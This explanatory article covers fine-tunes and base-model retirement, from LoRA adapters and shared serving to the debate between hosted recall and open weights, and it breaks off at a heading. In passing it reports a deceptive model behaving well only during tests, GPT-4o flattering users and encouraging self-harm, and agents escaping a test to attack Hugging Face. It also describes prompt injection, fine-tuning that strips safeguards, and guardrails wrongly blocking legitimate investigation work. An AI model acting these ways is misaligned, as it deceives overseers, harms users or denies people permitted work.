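# Hosted and Open-Weight Fine-Tunes When the Base Model Is Retired

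## What a fine-tune is and why it may depend on its base model

A fine-tune is an AI model made by further training an existing model, called the base model, usually on far less data than the original training used. Companies make fine-tunes so that a general language model will, for example, answer in a house style or handle the vocabulary of a trade. They start from an existing model because training one from scratch costs far more. When the base model is retired, some fine-tunes stop working and others keep working.

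Suppose a company had fine-tuned davinci, one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. OpenAI ran the training on its own servers and kept the resulting model there, so the company used it by sending requests over the internet. In July 2023 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that davinci would no longer be available from 4 January 2024. Developers who wanted a fine-tuned model after that date would have to train one on a newer base. The company still had its training data, but it had no model file to run elsewhere.

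Now suppose a second company had downloaded Mistral 7B, a model that anyone may copy, fine-tuned it on its own machine and saved the result to disk. Commercial services have since dropped Mistral 7B. For example, Databricks, which rents out access to many developers' models, retired it from its reserved-capacity service on 27 February 2026, according to its *AI models maintenance policy*. The second company's fine-tuned model would still run exactly as it did before.

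### Weights and further training

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The weights are arranged in rectangular grids, or matrices. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes of storage. Anyone with the weights and the program can run the model, but people without the weights can only ask someone else to run it.

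Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using examples collected by the developer, each pairing an input with the output it should produce. A training program measures how probable the model makes each wanted output, adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable, and repeats this over the whole set. Microsoft's guide to its fine-tuning service, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, gives a minimum of 10 examples, suggests starting with 50 good ones, and describes hundreds or thousands as best practice.

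A fine-tune's base model is the model it was trained from, which can itself be a fine-tune. Microsoft, for example, lets customers take an OpenAI model they have already fine-tuned and train it again on new examples, so the model they use may be two or three rounds of training removed from the one OpenAI released.

### A full copy or an adapter

The developer can store the result in one of two forms, and the choice decides whether the fine-tune needs its base afterwards.

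Full fine-tuning updates every weight and saves a complete new set. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes this as changing the original weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ₀. Each full fine-tune of GPT-3 therefore takes up another 350 gigabytes, and a hundred take up 35 terabytes. The new set contains everything needed to run the model, so the fine-tune still works if its owner deletes the base.

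An adapter is a small file that holds only the change, in compressed form. The commonest kind, LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), comes from the same paper. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs in order to learn a new task is much simpler than the model, so that a product of two thin matrices could stand in for it. For one weight matrix W of the base, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

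Here B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The developer chooses r, the rank of the adapter, and the constant α scales the change. Training adjusts only A and B, leaving W fixed. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the fine-tune begins as an exact copy of its base.

The saving can be calculated for a single matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper on LoRA's statistics, gives 4,096 as a typical width, and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. The adapter's size is proportional to its rank, r. With r = 16, B and A each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original.

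A whole adapter can be smaller still, because the developer need not adapt every matrix in the model. Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 at rank 4, using only two of the matrices in each attention layer (the part of the network that relates words to one another). The resulting file was 35 megabytes, a ten-thousandth the size of the base model. In their tests, models adapted this way did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better, which largely explains why the method spread.

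### Why an adapter is useless alone

When an input x reaches the adapted layer, the layer computes Wx + (α/r)BAx. The first term is the base model's output for that layer, and the second is a correction to it. The adapter file contains the 131,072 numbers in A and B, but the 16.8 million numbers in W cannot be reconstructed from them. Without W, the layer can compute only the correction. Hu and colleagues note that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need only 354 gigabytes of storage, but 350 of those are the base model, which must be present whenever any of the versions runs.

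An adapter needs the base model it was trained on. If another base has matrices of different dimensions, the adapter cannot be applied to it. Even if the dimensions match, the result may not be sensible, because training fitted the correction to the original base's weights. An adapter whose base is no longer on a model hub (a site where people publish and download weights) is unusable until its user finds another copy of that base.

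Anyone who has both the adapter and the base model can remove this dependence by merging them, which means adding (α/r)BA to W once for every adapted matrix and saving the sums. The result is a full set of weights that needs no separate base. It takes more disk space than the adapter, and merging requires a copy of the base, so it has to happen before the user loses access to one. Customers of a closed model cannot do this, since the provider releases neither the base nor, as a rule, the adapter.

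### Why providers share one base among many customers

Merging would be a poor choice for most companies that serve fine-tunes to the public. *CaraServe* (2024), a paper on running such services, points out that a copy of the base can have only one adapter merged into it at a time, so a provider with n merged fine-tunes must keep n copies of the base in memory. A provider that leaves the adapters unmerged can load the base once and compute each customer's correction as the request comes in.

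*S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single machine. *LoRA Land* (2024) reports running 25 fine-tunes of Mistral 7B for thousands of users on one graphics processor, loading each adapter from storage only when a user requested it.

Commercial services use the same design. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied a week of records from October 2025 at a firm they call Company X, which had more than a thousand adapters in use, including hundreds on the most popular bases. On one base in one region, the five busiest adapters took over 70% of the requests, and each of the others took well under 1%. The researchers estimate that an average general-purpose model takes up about 200 gigabytes and an adapter about 2, so five hundred adapters need about 1 terabyte, compared with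 100 terabytes for five hundred full copies. They suggest merging the few busiest adapters into copies of the base model and giving them their own servers. A service could therefore store some fine-tunes as adapters and others as full copies without customers knowing which they have.

Sharing a base also makes customers depend on one another. A small adapter costs little to keep only while other customers' use keeps the base loaded. Once most customers have moved to a newer model, the provider must either keep the 200-gigabyte base in memory for the few who remain or drop it along with every adapter that needs it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public grow roughly in line with the number of models served.

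### Which providers describe their method

Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes a service that loads the base model once, with its weights frozen. The service stores each customer's adapter separately and sends it to the base with the customer's request, for the length of that request only. Google Cloud's current documentation still presents adapter tuning as one of two approaches, alongside full fine-tuning. IBM's *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine tuning* likewise explains that IBM's service adds the adapter's weights to the base's weights when the model runs. Microsoft states that it uses LoRA, and its service covers several of OpenAI's closed models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

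OpenAI has been less open about its own platform. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, noted that the company did not disclose whether it trained all the weights or used a method that takes less compute. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) found no detailed explanation in the official documentation and assumed LoRA. That assumption is reasonable given what Microsoft does with the same models, but it is unconfirmed, and there is even less evidence about the davinci fine-tunes of 2023.

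Whether a hosted fine-tune can technically run without its base matters little to the customer, because the provider's rules also tie the fine-tune to its base. OpenAI states that fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models, and Microsoft had the same rule in a 2024 copy of *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*. Even if OpenAI had stored the first company's davinci fine-tune as a complete 350-gigabyte model that could run without davinci, the company would have lost it on the day davinci was shut down, because it had no access to the file.

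### Public weights and rented machines

A model can be both "open" and "hosted", though people often treat the terms as opposites. "Open" means that the public can download the base model's weights, while "hosted" means that the fine-tune runs on a provider's machines. A company may fine-tune an open model on a rented service for convenience, and many providers offer this. Microsoft's service supports Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, both downloadable, as well as closed models.

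| Example | Are the base weights public? | Whose machines run the fine-tune? | If the service retires the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci, fine-tuned at OpenAI | No | OpenAI's | The fine-tune stops, and the customer cannot rebuild it on the same base |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on a rented service | Yes | The service's | The fine-tune stops there; it can run elsewhere if the customer has downloaded the weights |
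| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on a company's own computer | Yes | The company's | Nothing changes |

The first row is a hosted fine-tune in the strict sense, a customer's version of a closed model that runs only on the servers of the provider or its cloud partner. The other two rows are open-weight fine-tunes, regardless of who owns the machines they run on. The table has no row for a closed base model on the customer's own computer, because the provider would first have to give that customer the weights.

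In the mixed case, much depends on whether the customer gets the fine-tune as a file. Some services allow this. In a code sample for tuning models on Google's cloud, hosted on the documentation site Mintlify, the job writes its output to a storage address that the customer supplies. A customer who never collects the file is still better placed than the davinci customer, because the base remains public and can be tuned again elsewhere on the same data to produce a near equivalent. Databricks has retired Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B from its service, but this did not remove any copies that people had already downloaded.

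### Retirement and recall

Four words for the end of a model's life need keeping apart, and the companies themselves use them loosely.

Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, and the model still works after it. Shutdown is the date from which the provider's standard service no longer answers requests to the model. OpenAI defines both terms this way, but in its timeline for closing self-serve fine-tuning, it writes that fine-tuned models will keep working until their base is "deprecated", by which it seems to mean shut down. Retirement is the planned end of a model's service as a whole, usually for commercial or technical reasons, though Databricks uses the word only for the final date.

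Recall means taking a model out of use because it is flawed, including the copies and fine-tunes already in other people's hands.

A shutdown ends one way of accessing a model but does not necessarily delete anything. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers on request. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date.

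When one company shuts down a model, another can keep offering it. OpenAI set the shutdown of text-davinci-003, a later relative of davinci, for 4 January 2024. Microsoft, which sold the same model through its own cloud, let existing customers keep using it until 14 June, according to the schedule in *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*. Microsoft also removes an individual fine-tune from active service if nobody has used it for 15 days, but it keeps the fine-tune, and the customer can restart it at any time.

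After a retirement, it is harmless and even welcome if the provider can still switch the model back on or a partner still serves it. In a recall, either matters a great deal, because the model is not yet out of use.

When OpenAI retired davinci, it said it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity and invest in a newer interface. It named no defect in the old models and gave customers six months to move. The retirement is good evidence that a provider can cut off every hosted fine-tune of a base model on a date it chooses, but weak evidence of how OpenAI would act if it discovered something dangerous, when six months would be far too long. Under OpenAI's current policy, minimum notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

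Acting quickly would not be enough to withdraw a Mistral 7B fine-tune stored on a company's office disk, because the base model's developer may not know the fine-tune exists and the company may have shared copies. When Databricks retired Mistral 7B, only users of its own service lost access to the model.

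## The case for keeping fine-tunes on the provider's servers

Some AI risk researchers conclude that developers should keep the weights of the most capable models on servers they control, because a developer cannot fix or withdraw copies of a flawed model that others have downloaded. They write mainly about base models, but the conclusion also covers fine-tunes, because a provider can keep fine-tunes on its own servers only if it has kept the base model there.

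A flaw in a base model tends to pass into the models that other people build from it, and some flaws are found only after release. A provider that hosts a base model and all its fine-tunes knows where each one is and can change it or shut it down. Once the weights are public, nobody can do that, so a flaw found late stays in whatever copies people have kept.

### How flaws spread from a base model

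Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) set out most of this argument in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A foundation model is general enough to serve as the base for many products. Other developers may use it unchanged for a task its maker never tested, fine-tune it, or connect it to other software. The researchers argue that the original model's unresolved flaws carry over in every case.

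A base model may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes such a model to summarise contracts. The training examples are ordinary contracts with good summaries, so they don't teach the model to ignore hidden instructions. The fine-tune would probably still follow them, and the firm might not know.

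Fine-tuning can also undo repairs that the base model's developer has already made. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's safety training. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its own GLM models, so it is not simply closed developers' case against their open competitors. The framework also warns that if a few open models underlie a large share of the world's applications, one flaw can make many products fail together. A popular closed model concentrates risk in the same way, but its host can repair it for everyone at once.

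### Why testing misses some flaws

This matters mainly because developers are unlikely to find every serious flaw before release. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons to expect them to miss some. Testers can try only a small part of what people will use a general model for. Some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems, or when attackers try things the testers did not think of. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Other risks arise only after testing, when people find ways to get more capability out of the same model.

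They illustrate the last point with an invented case. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send per hour. Software agents built on the model, which used to stall within minutes, can now run continuously, and journalists discover that a political group is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The weights have not changed, so a test before release could easily have missed the danger. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few customers whose work depends on the model, such as emergency services.

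*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version.

### What a host can do

Going back to an earlier version is one of several measures a host can take. O'Brien, Ee and Williams sort them into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. A provider could stop a single customer's fine-tune and leave the rest running, or filter one kind of output from all of them while it worked on a fix. The researchers want providers to have these options because a full shutdown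 hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, and a provider with no milder option may hesitate to act at all.

A host can also intervene before a fine-tune is made. Seger and colleagues point out that a company offering fine-tuning through an API (a connection through which customers' programs send requests) can inspect the training data. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it without showing anyone their data.

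In an appendix to their 2023 paper on the hazards of fine-tuning downloadable models, Chan and colleagues compare that approach with hosted fine-tuning. Hosted fine-tuning is easier because the provider supplies the computers and training code, and the customer needs only a few commands. It was also cheap at the time, with OpenAI charging $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The provider can screen the data for signs of malicious intent. But customers cannot change the training method, and they may have "limited version stability" because the provider can drop older models when it releases new ones. Chan and colleagues judge fine-tuning of downloadable models to be generally more powerful, with more potential for both benefit and harm.

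They concede a point about version stability that defenders of hosting cannot refute. OpenAI ended the davinci fine-tunes using the same power that a provider would need to recall a fine-tune. Contracts can limit when a provider uses that power, but a provider cannot recall a fine-tune that it is technically unable to stop.

Screening training data is far from reliable. Seger and colleagues claim only that monitoring "may go some way" towards containing the spread of flaws, Chan and colleagues note that customers may find the filters easy to get round, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards. Hosting still helps when the filters fail, because a harmful fine-tune remains on the provider's machines and the provider can stop it as soon as somebody notices.

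A partner that also serves the model, as Microsoft did with text-davinci-003, leaves a more serious gap, because a recall has to cover both companies. O'Brien, Ee and Williams therefore advise developers to be especially careful with partners who hold the weights.

### Why publication cannot be undone

A developer who hosts a model can watch how people use it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists these powers and adds that a download removes all of them "with respect to that copy". The developer keeps full control of the copies on its own servers, and may go on hosting fine-tunes of a model it has published, but it can no longer make sure that no other copy is running.

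The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that once weights are public, there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Model hubs such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which makes it harder to find and significantly hinders casual malicious users, but a determined person can still get it from someone who has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

According to the report, the copies are also hard to repair. A host can give every user a fix, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt one. Seger and colleagues explain why many people would not. Developers who build on ordinary open-source software usually fail to install its updates, even where the licence requires it. Some never learn that an update exists, and others find that it does not work with the rest of their system. Users of AI models also have less incentive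 to update, because a safety patch often removes something the model could do, whereas a software patch usually makes the program better for the person who installs it. An artist who uses an image generator to make nudes has a reason to refuse a version that no longer produces them, and a criminal has a stronger reason to refuse one that no longer helps with crime.

Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. One organisation may download a model many times, but at that scale OpenAI could not have contacted everyone with a copy, especially those who got it from somebody else. If evaluators had found the GPT-4o flaw in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected model and asked people to switch.

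Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional". Developers can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but they cannot make a published model closed again. This gives them some reason to wait even if they think publication is probably harmless, because waiting keeps both options open while they learn more about the model.

### What follows for release decisions

If developers can only partly correct a model after publishing it, they have to do most of their safety work beforehand. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that irreversibility makes "every pre-release action all the more important".

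Hosting also changes what developers should test. A host can evaluate the model much as customers will use it, with filters and monitoring in place. The developer of an open-weight model has to consider how others could modify it, so Seger and colleagues recommend that risk assessments cover harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that such fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Yet they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues would also set lower capability limits for open models, since a capability that is acceptable behind an API might be too dangerous to publish.

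Developers can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners examined the model first, then a wider group got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues mention hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage, in which a developer lets customers fine-tune the model on its servers for a while and sees what they make. They suggest the developer would normally leave the training data unrestricted during this trial, since the aim is to learn how people would misuse the model once the weights were public. If something went badly wrong, the developer could still stop every fine-tune and keep the weights private.

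### How severe the flaw has to be

Nobody cited here wants all models kept closed. Seger and colleagues write that open release has, on balance, done substantial good so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. They would withhold future models that could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon, "at least initially". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models can go straight to open release, yellow ones need restricted or staged release, and red ones should not be released at all. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot withdraw it, so the framework can offer only responses by the rest of society.

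A simple calculation shows why severity matters so much. Suppose a developer can either publish a model's weights today, or host the model for a year and publish them then if no serious flaw has appeared. Let B be the benefit to the public of having the weights a year earlier. Let p be the probability that a serious flaw comes to light during the year, and H the harm from it that a host could prevent and a publisher could not. Waiting is the better choice if

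pH > B

If p is 1%, H must be more than a hundred times as large as B. A model that sometimes gets dates wrong falls far short of that ratio, but one that could help cause an epidemic might easily exceed it, even if the developer thought the flaw very unlikely.

H also depends on what else is available. OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Withholding gpt-oss-120b would therefore have kept little from anyone who could download those models. The risk that a release adds to what already exists is called "marginal risk". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many small additions can still add up to a large one.

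Chan and colleagues argue that withholding a model can considerably delay others' access to its capabilities. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it halved every nine months, that cost would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000. This estimate applies to someone who has to train an equivalent from scratch, but other developers may publish one much sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If rivals are about to publish a capability anyway, a host that recalls its model may delay access to that capability by only months.

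### The facts on which the argument depends

H covers only the harm that hosting would prevent, so its size depends on what providers and users would actually do.

Being able to stop every fine-tune in an afternoon is of little use if the provider takes two months to decide to do it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams admit that a provider may hesitate because it fears lawsuits, lost revenue and damage to its reputation, or because a less careful competitor would take its customers. They recommend that providers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts and agree in advance on what customers will use instead.

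The irreversibility argument shows that copies of open weights can survive withdrawal, but hosting prevents harm only if people would otherwise keep using those copies. If nearly everyone moved to a newer model within weeks of a warning, hosting would prevent little accidental harm, though it could still matter for the few people who kept the old model because of its flaw.

Finally, the fine-tunes would have to inherit the base model's flaw. If further training usually removed it, a provider that shut down every fine-tune of a flawed base would cut off many customers whose models were sound.

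## The case for fine-tunes that no provider can withdraw

People who defend open weights generally accept that nobody can recall them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open models apart: more people can get them, users can modify them more freely, users can run them on their own machines, developers cannot withdraw access, and developers cannot monitor or moderate use. The paper argues that these properties produce benefits as well as risks, so irreversibility alone is not enough to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

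The signatories of a recent open letter to US policymakers make the same concession. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, organised by Microsoft (2026), says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but asks policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The letter had 32 signatories when it appeared on 24 July 2026 (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026) and 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

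### Who decides when a working model ends

The power to recall flawed fine-tunes also lets a provider switch off good ones, as OpenAI did when it retired davinci. OpenAI has since set a timetable for ending self-serve fine-tuning.

Retirement is more disruptive for the owner of a fine-tune than for an ordinary customer. Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned a model to summarise patient records, and its doctors have checked several thousand summaries. If the provider retires the base model, the hospital can train a new fine-tune on the same examples, but the result is a different model with its own mistakes, so the doctors have to start checking again. If the hospital holds the weights, it can keep using the old model until it is ready to switch. The letter refers to this interest when it says that companies do not want to "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build over time".

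Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that an AI truly belongs to its user only if its weights are open, whereas a company lets people use a closed model temporarily and on its own terms. The essay is neutral on the policy question and doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* extends the argument to countries, warning that dependence on a single supplier lets one government "switch off national capability overnight". It admits that nobody can recall released weights or add guardrails to them later.

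The same editorial points out that many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, for instance, has more customers if thousands of small firms run their own models than if a few laboratories run everything. This is a reason to discount the letter's claims about the national interest, but the hospital has the same problem whatever Nvidia's motives are.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. One question was whether the developer had published a deprecation policy explaining what deprecation means and what users should do about it. A developer could also earn the point if there was no risk of deprecation, and the researchers gave the example of a developer that openly releases its weights.

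That criterion works for a fine-tune on the owner's own disk, but it is too lenient for one that exists only on a rented service. It also measures transparency rather than safety. If a user faces no risk of deprecation, the developer cannot recall the model, which would count as a failure in an index of recall readiness.

### Research and audits need a model that stays fixed

To check a published result, a second researcher has to run the same model as the first. Kapoor and colleagues say that closed developers have undermined such checks by regularly retiring models. The problem is worse for hosted fine-tunes, because a study that used one can't be repeated once its base model is shut down, even if the researchers saved every training example.

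A model may also change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer models through an API and found none that let an outsider confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the developer's safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The document does not link the two sets of names, so an auditor cannot tell which dated version produced the reported scores. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

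Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking, directly or through broad clauses about competing products. One researcher did the scoring using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked the evidence. The study therefore establishes what outsiders can verify, but does not show that the companies secretly swap models.

Someone with the weights can identify a model by computing a hash, a short code derived from the whole file that changes if any weight changes. An auditor can publish the hash of the fine-tune she tested, and anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the same one. She can also study the model without the provider's filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a project that simulated human behaviour, including abusive speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

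Kapoor and colleagues note that public weights are not enough for some research, which also needs the training data, for example to find out where a model's biases came from. A service that runs a public model also may not run it exactly as published. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI states the number format in which it serves gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which also serves the model, does not, although the format can affect the model's answers.

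A hosted service can also offer the same stability. Replicate, a company that rents out models, identifies every version by a hash and keeps old versions available. An auditor needs a fixed model and a way to confirm that it is fixed, and a provider could supply both without releasing any weights.

### Finding and repairing flaws without permission

The letter's signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). With public weights, many independent teams can look for flaws and fix them. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, makes a similar case in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. He grants that everyone, including attackers, can see an open model's vulnerabilities, but says this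 visibility also lets people fix them. He adds that a business deploying a model is responsible for securing it.

Outside researchers use this access. Casper and colleagues, who worry a good deal about open weights, say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best available. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safeguards first developed on open models, so hosted customers get some of the benefit too.

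Defenders also cite an emergency from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. The episode is good evidence that a provider's restrictions can block legitimate work during an emergency, but weaker evidence about repair, because Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion and did not need to fix a flaw in the model it was using.

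For the owner of a fine-tune, the practical benefit of holding the weights is speed. If a law firm holds the weights of its contract summariser and discovers that the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, the firm can train it further that afternoon and test the result. A hosted customer can also add training examples, but only by the provider's method and only while the provider offers fine-tuning.

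The same freedom lets people disable a model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to do so. Developers who publish a model's weights may also still withhold other information that people need to repair it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models have far more users, averaged 30.

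### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution is a method for assessing marginal risk, the danger that an open release adds:

marginal risk = risk with the open model − risk without it

Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies a year using existing tools, and 1,010 if a certain model were public. The model's marginal risk is the ten additional break-ins a year, even if it plays some part in hundreds of the 1,010.

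The researchers apply the method's six steps to automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security holes in other software. They first name the threat, which is that attackers, from lone hackers to states, could use an open model to search for holes. Next they consider what attackers can already do, which is a good deal. Fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs to find faults, have existed for years, and anyone can download the attack-testing kit Metasploit for free. They then list existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report bugs.

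The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make things worse. In February 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating vulnerability detection with one. A closed model would not clearly have been better, because security staff and criminals ask it for the same thing and its host would struggle to tell them apart. The fifth step is to consider new defences. Language models help here, and one project had used them to extend the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool. Finally, the researchers state their assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models will not shift the balance sharply towards attackers.

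On that basis they judged the marginal risk to be low. They applied the same six steps to fake sexual images of real people and judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open models let people without skill produce them, and users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person. The researchers thought it infeasible to stop the spread of the base models, some of which run on a phone. Although they are prominent defenders of open weights, they considered a crackdown on the distribution of fine-tunes made for this purpose "feasible and warranted".

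The low rating for vulnerability detection dates from 2024. Astral Codex Ten describes current AI systems as very good at hacking, perhaps better than any human, and says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anyone releasing a model now would have to redo the analysis, starting with the assumption about defenders' access.

OpenAI applied a version of this reasoning to gpt-oss. It tested harmful fine-tuning and published the models after concluding that the danger was not "substantially" greater than that of existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that this baseline keeps changing. They support open weights, but want shared standards and outside oversight to replace the developer's own judgement.

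### If the flaw is severe

The argument from independence is strongest for ordinary defects. If the hospital's summaries sometimes give the wrong date, the hospital can add a check, and it knows better than the provider whether the model is still worth using. The argument is weaker if a fine-tune can help someone start an epidemic, because most of the possible victims have no connection to its owner, and the owner's convenience is a poor reason to leave it running. Who decides that a flaw is severe remains a concern, since a provider could describe a commercial retirement as a safety measure.

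Researchers have even more reason to study a severely flawed model, because they need to find out what went wrong. But a few of them could study it under controlled access while everyone else lost the model. Outside inspection is still valuable, particularly if it finds the flaw sooner. Outside repair is less useful, because someone who wants the dangerous ability will not install the patch.

Marginal risk still matters when a flaw is severe, because recalling one of several equally dangerous public models changes little. If no other model offers the same help, a marginal-risk assessment weighs against publication. But developers make this assessment before release, based on the threats they know about, and they most need a recall for a flaw that nobody foresaw. Even if the assessment shows that a feared misuse adds little risk, it cannot rule out a later need to recall the model. Kapoor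 and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not cover such "unknown unknowns". It also leaves out scenarios in which AI systems seize power and offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says his company has never sought a ban. He objects to capable open models, especially in biology, where he thinks a model might help turn a virus into a weapon quickly while defences would take years to build. He wants mandatory safety tests for every powerful model, open or closed. Critics reply that Anthropic benefits commercially when people distrust cheaper open competitors.

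### Long support with an emergency shutdown

Supporters of hosting can also answer that customers need stability, which a provider can promise without publishing the weights. A contract could guarantee a base model and all its fine-tunes for, say, seven years, and allow an earlier shutdown only for a serious safety flaw. The hospital's model could not then be retired for commercial reasons during that time. Replicate's hashes show that a host can also prove to auditors that a model has not changed.

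Hosts can keep a model running after its developer stops serving it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API, and served one of Cohere's models for about eleven months after Cohere had stopped. Those were base models with many users. A provider would charge more to keep a base model in memory for a handful of fine-tunes, but some customers would pay.

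Such a contract would remove most of the commercial grievance, which is probably the most common one. The customer would still depend on the provider to stay in business, keep its word and use the emergency clause honestly. An independent body could rule on whether an emergency was genuine, but that would not help a customer whose provider went bankrupt or whose provider's government ordered the service cut off. The only sure protection against those events is a copy of the weights, and once customers have copies, the provider can no longer carry out a complete recall.

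## What has happened to hosted fine-tunes when their base was retired

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the models and services that the company has shut down or plans to shut down, going back to 2022. Some of the fine-tunes on the list ended on the same day as their base model, some lasted 25 days longer, and some lasted more than two years longer. Microsoft, which sells many of the same models, has followed a different timetable. A base model's retirement date is therefore not enough to determine when a fine-tune will stop.

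### The end of the GPT-3 fine-tunes

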